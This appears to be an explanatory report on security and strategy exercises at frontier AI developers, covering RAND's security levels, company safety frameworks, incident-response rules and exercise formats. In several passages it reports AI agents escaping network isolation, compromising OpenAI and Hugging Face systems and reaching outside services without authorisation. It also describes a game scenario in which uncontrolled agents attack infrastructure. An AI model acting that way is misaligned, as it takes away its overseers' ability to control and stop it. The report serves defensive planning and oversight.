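# Wargames and simulation exercises for security and strategy decisions at AI developers

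## What exercises are, and what AI developers need to defend

In a security or strategy exercise, people work through decisions or procedures in an invented situation before they face a real one. Armed forces, governments and businesses have used exercises for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have their own reasons to use them. Someone may steal a model. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, may evade its controls. Executives may have a few hours to decide whether to halt a training run or hold back a release.

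It is easier to argue for running an exercise than to show that it worked. Staff may not leave with a shared threat model, meaning similar enough views of who might attack or what might fail, by what route, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. An executive who halts a model in a game might not do so when facing real rivals, with real money and a career at stake. Little public evidence on either point comes from inside AI companies, so much of it has to come from games with other players and from other fields.

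### Tabletop exercises, wargames, live drills and red teaming

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response to an unfolding scenario. A facilitator runs the session and introduces "injects", new pieces of information that require a decision. At an AI developer, the inject might be an alert that an agent has contacted an outside server, followed ten minutes later by a message from the research lead that stopping the run would waste weeks of work. Nobody touches a real system, which keeps the exercise cheap but also lets people promise actions they couldn't carry out during a real incident at three in the morning.

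A wargame has opposing teams, and each team's decisions change the situation the others face. One team might play a foreign intelligence service that wants a developer's model, another the developer's security staff, and a third a rival company deciding whether to release its own model first. In a process called adjudication, someone decides what results from the teams' moves, using judgement, rules, dice or software.

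In a live drill, staff carry out a real procedure on real or copied systems while someone times or checks the result. For example, an on-call engineer gets an order to stop a job on a copy of the training cluster, and someone measures the time from the order until the last process ends.

People use the terms "tabletop exercise", "role-playing game" and "wargame" loosely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) uses all three for the same game.

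Red teaming differs from these exercises because it tests a system rather than the people who must decide what to do once the system fails. A red team attacks an organisation's own defences to find weaknesses. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes teams of its strongest models that keep trying to reach the live internet or break out of their security boundaries. These tests show the company whether the boundaries hold, but not how its managers would respond to a breach.

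An incident of 20 September 2026 shows the difference. An agent in an OpenAI training environment reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The monitoring system caught this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. It should have stopped automatically but did not, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A red team could have found the network gap, and a live drill would probably have exposed the broken automatic stop. The confusion over whether to stop the run is a suitable subject for a tabletop exercise. OpenAI has since built a central control that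 halts a job within 35 seconds of an instruction, but somebody still has to give that instruction.

### What there is to defend

The most obvious asset to defend is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into training. A thief who steals the weights needs none of these to train the model, only its basic design and some computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The defender's one advantage is that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block.

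Algorithmic know-how is less bulky than model weights, and some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak in a conversation at a party. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while stolen know-how helps with every later model, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. Security specialists at the workshop behind the report worried most about people giving insights away through bribery, coaxing or careless talk. Such a leak may not set off any alarm, which makes it hard to design a drill around.

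Training and evaluation systems need protection from tampering as well as theft. *AI Integrity*, from the policy institute IAPS, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise an AI system's behaviour. An attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in a model by corrupting its training data, without stealing the weights. They can also get a dangerous model approved by corrupting the evaluations, which are the tests a developer runs on a model before release.

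The attacker can also be the model under test. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

So developers also need to defend their control over their own agents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. An event like the one in July plausibly triggers both, and a tabletop exercise is an easy way to find out whether the staff agree on who leads.

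### RAND's five security levels

Calling a company "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defined a security level (SL) for each, drawing partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Rough upper size of the operation |
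|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
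| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

The levels are cumulative, and each has a list of suggested measures. SL3 gives fewer people access to the weights and adds a programme against insider threats, meaning harm by a person or AI agent with authorised access. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use, behind eight independent layers of security. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks in its class, but for SL5 it requires only that one could plausibly make that claim. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It offered the scale as a tool for calibration, not as a certification standard.

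RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Given this disagreement among specialists, there is little reason to expect a chief executive and a head of research to start an exercise with the same view of the threat.

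Later work has extended the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five classes of attacker and add a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its algorithmic insights, so it now has to specify which of the two a stated level applies to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted detailed requirements for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the developers. The draft addresses both theft and sabotage, and covers research, software, and model inputs and outputs as well as weights. It also classes a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, but leaves the specific countermeasures to later versions.

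The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. Buildings and specialised hardware take years, so most of the work has to come before that decision. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough.

### Who decides in a crisis

Six parties usually matter: the security lead, the research lead, the chief executive, the board, the lawyers and the officials the company would call. Many claims about their incentives are inferred from their jobs rather than from measured behaviour, and individuals will differ.

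A security lead takes the blame for a breach and gets little credit for a year without one, so tighter access looks attractive, but it slows the research lead's work. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that the number of people with authorised access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A developer that stops a run can also lose far more than the hours of the stoppage. Mediafax reported that after the September incident, OpenAI decided not to return the model involved to training and planned a new run instead. A research lead who argues against a halt isn't necessarily careless, because the halt would be a real loss for their team.

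For a chief executive, a halt is also a public signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes an open split in 2026 between OpenAI and its rival Anthropic over whether pausing was necessary. Press coverage portrayed OpenAI as the first to give way, and both companies were heading towards stock market listings. Boards are less directly involved in such decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Directors answer for the whole company but depend on management for the facts, and in a fast incident they may get those facts only after the decision has been made.

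Lawyers focus on deadlines and liability. OpenAI's framework requires staff to determine, during an incident, whether the law requires a report to the authorities and by when. Fortune (2026) covered a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law, SB 53, when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputes the allegation, but a violation could bring millions of dollars in fines. Counsel may therefore want careful wording while the security lead wants everyone to write down what they know.

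Government officials have things the company lacks, especially classified intelligence about attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for governments to share this intelligence with developers and to invest in protections that no single company can justify commercially. It drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Several of the researchers who wrote it work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their advice. The commercial point still seems right, because a company pays the full cost of SL5 while much of the benefit goes to the public. Officials have the opposite problem, since they care about national security and don't lose money when a product is delayed.

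### Where the exercises came from

Wargaming has long served to train military officers and explore possible futures. By the 1960s analysts were gaming nuclear catastrophes, and in the same decade Herman Kahn at RAND pioneered the written scenario as a planning tool. The oil company Shell made scenarios famous in business when it came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. Business wargames have spread over the past two decades, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who review this history, consider them well suited to uses such as responding to supply chain disruptions and cybersecurity incidents. They also find the scholarship limited. Much of the expertise stays inside military universities and think tanks, and practitioners have published more than academics about games in companies, so the case for business wargaming rests largely on practitioners' own claims.

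Role-play about AI strategy is much newer. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveyed ways of thinking about where AI might go, from novels to expert polls, and judged participatory methods such as workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising. That judgement led to Intelligence Rising, a game about states and technology companies racing to build transformative AI, which began as free-form role-play in 2018. Such games typically treat a company as a single actor among several. A developer that wants to prepare its own staff needs an exercise with roles inside the company, so that its security lead and research lead can disagree. Cyber incident exercises are a closer precedent for this.

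### Training people, testing plans and forecasting events

Organisers often use a single afternoon's exercise to train people, test a plan and forecast events. These purposes need different designs because success means something different for each.

Training succeeds if the participants act better later, so the facilitator can pause, explain and let a team try again. A test of a plan succeeds if it finds a fault, and a facilitator who helps the team past the fault ruins the test. Suppose a developer replays OpenAI's September incident, and an experienced engineer notices that the automatic stop has failed and improvises a way to kill the run. The exercise went well as training, but it also revealed a serious failure in the plan, since the run was stopped only because that engineer happened to be present.

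Exercises are weakest at forecasting. Avin writes that no existing tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that such tools can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked back on. That doesn't show how likely theft is in reality, because the players were following the game's rules for a few hours and nobody risked prison. The three lead facilitators also report that running the games made them much more worried about an AI race ending in military conflict. Their worry isn't independent evidence that such a conflict is likely, because they had spent years running a game built around an AI race.

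A developer can better estimate how often its agents will escape by starting from its own monitoring records, but even those can be misleading. When OpenAI looked back after September, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had not flagged some of these cases at the expected severity.

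## What AI developers have promised and what they are known to run

In December 2023 OpenAI promised regular "safety drills", and in April 2025 it wrote that it would give them lower priority. In October 2026 a spokesperson said that the company runs exercises. These statements can all be true, because a company can run exercises it hasn't promised to run. A promise also doesn't show that any exercise took place, so a reader has to check what kind of evidence supports each claim.

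### Commitments, statements and records

A commitment is a written promise in a dated document, usually the safety framework that sets out how a developer will handle dangerous models. A statement, which is weaker, is a claim by someone at the company that an activity takes place. Documented practice requires a record that shows outsiders that a particular exercise happened and gives its date, the kinds of people who took part, the decisions they faced and, ideally, what the company changed afterwards. Developers publish many commitments and occasional statements about exercises, but very few records of actual exercises.

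Developers revise their frameworks often, so a promise is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from. The safest way to check whether it still stands is to find the passage in the oldest version and look for the same subject in every later one, including the change log. It also matters who can waive the promise and whether the developer wrote "we will" or the weaker "we may, if needed."

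A developer that hasn't promised to run exercises may still run them. Security teams have good reason to keep an exercise's findings private, because a list of unfixed weaknesses helps attackers. But that doesn't explain why a company would withhold the date, the number of participants and the general type of scenario.

### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI (2023) promised drills in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out when a model would be too dangerous to release or develop further. The Safety Advisory Group would call for them, with a recommended minimum of one a year, and the Preparedness team would manage them. OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory" and produce default responses to foreseeable emergencies. It also wanted to work out how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture".

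With that last aim, OpenAI proposed to include commercial pressure in its rehearsals. An exercise can easily leave this pressure out, and then everyone agrees to halt the dangerous model.

OpenAI could also easily avoid keeping the promise. A "recommended minimum" is less than a requirement, and drills went through the same approval process as other safety decisions, in which the advisory group's chair made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the decision. Executives could therefore turn down a drill meant to test them. OpenAI listed drills under accountability, alongside independent audits of its model evaluations, but it did not promise to have outside observers at the drills or to publish the results.

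The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a change log with twelve entries. In the tenth, OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills" and turn to continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards, which it called a more durable approach. The rest of the framework does not mention drills. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), covered the new risk categories, the faster evaluations and the new reports on safeguards, but not this change.

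OpenAI's choice is defensible because a yearly drill tests staff on one afternoon, while models and attack methods change within weeks. Red-teaming can run all the time and produce numbers. The second version also includes some tests of people among its examples of how to check a safeguard, such as measuring how quickly OpenAI's monitoring staff act, or studying whether suitably expert users understand a monitor's warning and act on it before serious harm occurs. Such a test comes close to a live drill for operational staff.

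It doesn't reach the people at the top, though. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so under the old recommendation each of them could have expected about one drill. Now a member can serve a full term without any. Yet the second version still gives the group and the company's leaders very hard decisions:

- They must "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.
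- They may have to handle a fast-moving risk through an urgent review.
- They may relax the company's safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

OpenAI soon faced the decision about a Critical model in practice. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. These pauses are better evidence that OpenAI will stop training than any drill could be, but they came after its agents had broken into another company's systems, so they don't show what it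 would have done without that incident.

The same post set out a new default response. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 2023 drills were supposed to develop defaults much like this one, but OpenAI described no rehearsals of it.

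### What OpenAI's later documents add

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document gives a fuller account of incident response. An alert may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge how severe the event is, notify the right teams, contain the damage and look for the root cause. Afterwards, OpenAI wrote, "we may also conduct a retrospective if needed". The framework provides for regular staff training against insider threats, along with red-teaming and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems, but it does not commit OpenAI to rehearsing the response plan.

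The two frameworks also define disaster differently for OpenAI's staff. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Each threshold suits its purpose, but a lawyer using the legal definition and a research lead using the other could agree that an event is "severe" while picturing harms at least a hundred times apart in cost. OpenAI's advisory group reviews and approves threat models under the Preparedness Framework, so the company has official ones. A facilitator could check whether the on-call engineer and the chief executive share them by asking both which events would justify a halt.

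In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and in September it published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company is working on a framework to codify these practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures that include red-teaming the test environments, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and an alert that reaches an on-call person and automatically pauses the run. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. They would make a good basis for a live drill because they set out what should happen and who should be told, but they are still only a commitment.

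Outside assessors may eventually supply better records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, and in some cases to its researchers and technical documents. Their assignments cover the models, the monitoring and the alignment tests, but not how managers behave in an emergency. But an assessor that already has this access could fairly easily watch one exercise and confirm publicly that it took place and that the company fixed the problems it found.

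### Anthropic's incident procedures

Anthropic made a more specific promise than OpenAI. In October 2024, in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework), it promised to develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios and to run exercises to make sure it was ready. Its examples were pausing training when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and dealing with severe jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a released model's safeguards.

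Those examples match the decisions that this kind of training is for. The commitment to exercises was explicit, but it set no minimum frequency and did not oblige Anthropic to publish anything about them. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 in February 2026. The 2024 wording is good evidence of what the company intended at the time, but it can be cited as a current obligation only if it also appears in the current version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further changes to capability thresholds, redactions and how the company governs and reviews such reports.

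The Risk Report is useful for designing exercises because it sets out a threat model for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, with specific pathways to harm. It also breaks the company's safety argument into separate claims, such as the claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A facilitator could give participants those claims and ask which they would stop believing after a particular alert.

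Anthropic has been fairly open about real failures. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' own behaviour, and announced plans for an independent review by METR. Reviews of real incidents are better evidence than exercise reports in one respect, because the pressure was real. But they cover only what has already happened, so they can't show a company how its executives would respond to a theft of its weights before one occurs.

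### Planning for "the day after"

The most direct public evidence that executives take part in scenario work is an Axios report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). It said that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event. They expected the event to be a cyberattack, most likely one that cut off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

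An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and said that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not name the other companies, so the article is not evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in particular.

In its answer, OpenAI describes something close to a tabletop exercise but doesn't say who attends, how often they meet, whether anyone has to decide under time pressure, or what has changed as a result. OpenAI no longer promises drills, and its answer doesn't establish that these exercises continue the safety drills of 2023. Anthropic once promised exercises but has not said whether it holds them. Companies decline to comment for many reasons, so this silence should count neither for nor against Anthropic.

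Much of the planning that Curi describes aims to influence legislation rather than to provide security training. It includes red-teaming worst cases but focuses on educating members of Congress before an event, so that the companies can shape the laws politicians pursue afterwards. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut AI down. They also expect obstacles: legislators who understand little about the technology, an economy that depends heavily on AI construction, and freely downloadable models that no American law can recall.

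An exercise about fallout starts after the disaster has happened. Its players are mostly policy staff, press officers and chief executives, and they do well if the company keeps the trust of the public and legislators. This could prepare a company for a congressional hearing without making it any better at stopping the run that led to the hearing. An exercise about prevention has to start earlier, when the alert is still ambiguous and a halt might prove an expensive mistake, and it needs to include the security and research leads.

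Fallout planning may still help with prevention, because a chief executive who has spent an afternoon imagining the aftermath may take the next warning more seriously. It could also have the opposite effect if executives come to see the event as inevitable and think they can only manage it. Curi's reporting doesn't indicate which effect is more likely.

### The exercises run by CISA

A government agency, rather than a developer, ran one of the better documented exercises to involve a frontier AI company. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from government agencies and companies, including OpenAI, took part in the four-hour exercise. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, focusing on how companies and agencies would share information and coordinate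 their response.

CISA held a second exercise in September 2024, built around an AI incident in the financial sector, and used both exercises to develop its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report AI-related incidents and weaknesses to CISA, what information to include, and what the agency may do with it. The public has not seen a comparable product from any exercise inside a developer.

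Their scope was narrow, however. A company's delegates could learn whom to call at CISA and still not know whether their own chief executive would agree to make the call. CISA had no need to find out who inside OpenAI could halt a training run. Four hours with dozens of organisations leaves little time for any one company's internal disagreements, and delegates have reason not to air those in front of competitors and officials. The playbook sets out procedures for cooperation but doesn't record how any company performed.

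### What the law requires

According to CIO Dive, California's frontier AI law requires model builders to disclose their risk management protocols, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes developers responsible for reducing the risks from their systems and for documentation that officials can review. Fortune noted in July 2026 that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt such a policy.

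Neither the California law nor the EU code appears to require tabletop exercises or staff drills. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of both, and the document includes response plans, reporting procedures and security tests but no exercises. This is indirect evidence that exercises aren't required, since a company may interpret the law in its own favor.

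The California law may discourage promises about exercises. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that pledged yearly drills in its framework could be penalized for skipping one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to run drills but leave them out of the framework. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law, and keeps practices that go beyond legal requirements in the Preparedness Framework.

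Reporting deadlines do give developers a reason to run exercises. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that has never practised deciding whether an event is reportable could spend much of the 24 hours on that question. Regulators who wanted more information could ask just for the date of the last exercise, the type of scenario, the seniority of the participants, and whether the company has fixed the faults it found. These details would not help an attacker much.

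| Developer | Promise | Evidence of practice | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year | Took part in CISA's exercise of June 2024 | CISA's playbook, which does not assess individual companies |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Drills given lower priority; no exercises in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 | A spokesperson told Curi that teams discuss and work through scenarios | None in the frameworks of 2025 and 2026 |
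| Anthropic | Procedures for incident scenarios, and exercises to test readiness, in version 2 of its policy (2024); policy rewritten in February 2026 | Named in Curi's report on scenario planning; declined to comment | Risk reports and accounts of real incidents |

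## Choosing the decision to train and the format that fits it

An organiser has to pick one decision to train and write down who owns it, how long that person has and what would count as a good answer. "Being ready for a breach" is too broad to rehearse because it covers the engineer who reads the alert, the security lead who cuts off an account, the lawyer who works out whether to notify the authorities, and the chief executive who takes a call from the US government. These people have different deadlines and are likely to make different mistakes. The organiser should choose the format after choosing the decision, because a format that suits the chief executive may be useless to the engineer.

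### From a vague aim to a training objective

According to the *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) from FEMA, the US disaster agency, the fixes that people agree on after an exercise should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The same criteria work for setting an exercise's objective at the start, and "be ready for a breach" clearly meets only the criterion of relevance. In FEMA's exercise programme, planners derive objectives from the organisation's priorities, and evaluators later judge the exercise against those objectives. Without an objective, evaluators can report little more than that people seemed engaged.

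The organiser can turn the aim into an objective by repeatedly asking what somebody would have to decide. For example, "be ready for a breach" might become "contain an agent that has escaped", and then "decide whether to halt the training run it belongs to". A sponsor may find this disappointingly narrow. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a guide for people who commission games, explains that broad questions tend to generate topics for later analysis, while focused ones generate more specific hypotheses. A company should start with broad questions if it doesn't yet know what to worry about, but it needs narrow ones if it wants an engineer to act correctly in the middle of the night.

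### Who may halt a training run at night

Under its published procedure, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes under the pause rule to show that the alarm is false. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the central stop, which takes 35 seconds. The worst case is therefore about 61 minutes, of which the stop itself takes one per cent. A faster switch would not have resolved the confusion over whether to stop the September run, so the decision is the part to train.

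OpenAI's rule gives that decision to three teams without naming a person, so people on those teams can easily wait for one another to act. A developer should name one owner, such as the on-call safety engineer, and a deputy who takes over if the owner hasn't answered within five minutes. It should also state in writing that the owner can pause a run without anyone's approval and won't be penalized if the pause proves unnecessary. This authority needs to be explicit because the technical ability to stop a run is widely shared. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, either a researcher or a monitoring system can signal Control Room to end a job.

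The rule helps the engineer by putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants the run to continue, who must show conclusively that no breach happened. But OpenAI's post doesn't define conclusive evidence, and an engineer shouldn't have to invent a definition at 3:20 a.m. A developer could decide in advance to accept logs showing that the agent contacted only an approved internal server, if a second person from security confirms them. It could also decide to reject a researcher's assurance that the model does this all the time.

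The objective might then read: "Within 30 minutes of being paged for a top-priority alert between midnight and 6 a.m., the on-call safety engineer will either record the evidence that the alarm is false or order the stop, without asking permission."

Success should depend on whether the engineer followed the rule, whatever the facilitator later reveals about the alert. If every scenario hides a real breach, staff will learn to halt at once and score perfectly. So the organiser needs three scenarios: a real breach, a false alarm that the logs clearly disprove, and an alert that nobody could settle in half an hour, for which the rule requires a pause. An engineer who halts all three runs has wrongly stopped for the false alarm. Needless halts waste time on a very expensive cluster, but missing a real breach also costs money. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*,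 reports experts' estimates that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing just to investigate the July break-in.

Automation may change which decision needs training. If the monitoring system stops the run automatically overnight, someone has to decide in the morning whether to restart it, with the research lead in the room and the schedule slipping. That decision needs its own owner and objective, as does the decision to release a finished model. Fortune (2025) reported that a four-person panel led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter has the authority to halt releases at OpenAI. Time pressure would add little to an exercise for that panel, whose members need practice in questioning the company's evidence.

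### Comparing the formats

Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish decision games, tabletop exercises and full-scale wargames. They report that decision games take the least time to develop, but give a preparation time only for full-scale wargames. The other preparation times below, and the playing time of a live drill, are rough estimates for a developer that already has a written procedure and a test cluster.

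| Format | Playing time | People needed to run it | Preparation | Realism | What it can train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | One to two hours | One facilitator | Hours or days | Low, since choices usually have no consequences | Applying a rule and explaining the reasons |
| Tabletop exercise | About half a day | Often one facilitator, plus a note-taker | Weeks | Good for arguments between departments, poor for equipment | Sharing information, settling who decides |
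| Full-scale wargame | Several days, sometimes over a week | Several facilitators, adjudicators and note-takers | Months to a year or more | Good for rivals who react, poor for equipment | Strategy against opponents |
| Live drill | Minutes to hours | Engineers, a timekeeper and a safety supervisor | Days or weeks | High for the procedure, low for commercial pressure | Carrying out a procedure in time |

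In a decision game, the facilitator presents a situation, asks the players what they would do and then questions their reasoning. The format works online with little loss in the quality of the information collected. To train the decision about whether to halt at night, a facilitator could send the same alert to 20 on-call engineers and have each write down an answer before anyone speaks. If eight would halt and twelve would wait, the company has found an important disagreement in a single meeting.

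A half-day tabletop exercise gives people time to disagree. The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. The facilitators found that players were often more engaged and more creative in person, partly because email distracted them less. That favours a meeting room for an exercise about delaying a release. For the night halt exercise, though, the engineers should probably stay at home with their phones and laptops, as they would in a real incident.

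Full-scale wargames are the best of these formats for modelling complicated interactions, but a procedure can change while the organisers are still planning. OpenAI announced its 30-minute pause rule in August 2026 and Control Room in November. If a team had started planning a wargame around the old stop procedure that summer, the procedure might have been obsolete by the time the wargame was ready. Full-scale wargames make more sense for questions about slower-moving situations, such as how rivals and foreign states would react if a developer held back its best model for a year.

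Only a live drill can show that the stop order works. A designer at IDA, a US defence research institute, said that wargames "lean very hard into abstraction", unlike exercises with real equipment. CIOL notes that under Control Room a research process may keep running after it loses authorisation, although it can get no more model output. The timekeeper should therefore stop the clock at the last output. Raj reports that the system denies all requests if Control Room becomes unavailable, so switching it off during a drill would stop research across the company. That is a good reason to practise on a copy.

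A developer can use more than one format. MIT Lincoln Laboratory combines short games, which players can repeat many times in one sitting, with longer, more detailed ones, and considers this effective for complex tasks. Although the laboratory is assessing its own method, the combination fits the night halt well. Engineers could work through a ten-minute alert every month and carry out a live drill every quarter.

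### Bartels's four kinds of policy game

Duration says little about what a game is for. Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND, divided games that inform policy into four kinds, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

- A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop.
- In an alternative conditions game, the organiser varies the circumstances and compares the decisions that people make.
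- Players in an innovation game look for options that break with current practice.
- In an evaluation game, someone judges the players' actions against a standard.

Bartels designed this typology around collecting information, while Lawfare lists teaching as a separate use of wargames. Evaluation games still come close to training, because the night-halt objective already sets a standard and the engineer can find out afterwards where they fell short. System exploration games are useful earlier. If the security lead and the research lead separately describe how a model might escape, the organiser can see whether they share a threat model, but neither will have practised responding to an escape. An innovation game suits a company that has no halt procedure yet.

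Alternative conditions games are mostly for research. A developer could use one to study whether executives halt less readily when a rival is about to release a model. But one session with five executives can't separate the effect of the rival from the effect of those five personalities.

For teaching, Bartels recommends different designs for different lessons. Mini-games of 10 to 15 minutes, often with a single decision and a fixed set of choices, convey one concept, which should be about enough to teach the pause rule. Games with more elaborate rules are good for showing how a system works, but they take longer to build and learn. Role-playing games let experienced people from different specialities learn from one another and build trust, so they should suit a developer's leadership.

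Bartels points out that role-play can also leave players firmly convinced of something false, because the instructor can't check everything they tell each other. For example, executives might halt a model, see the facilitator's imaginary rivals do the same, and conclude that halting has no downside.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has documented a short, two-hour format in some detail in its "Day After" series, about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. By October 2025 the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per session, according to Rich Girven of RAND. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants on an AI-designed virus. The series has since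 grown to hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

The design is simple enough to copy. Ten to 16 people play senior US officials who must advise the president, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players need no preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to do. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again, then critique their first answers. A note-taker records the judgements that the discussion depended on and the capabilities and plans that the players wished they had.

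*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun to take over factories.

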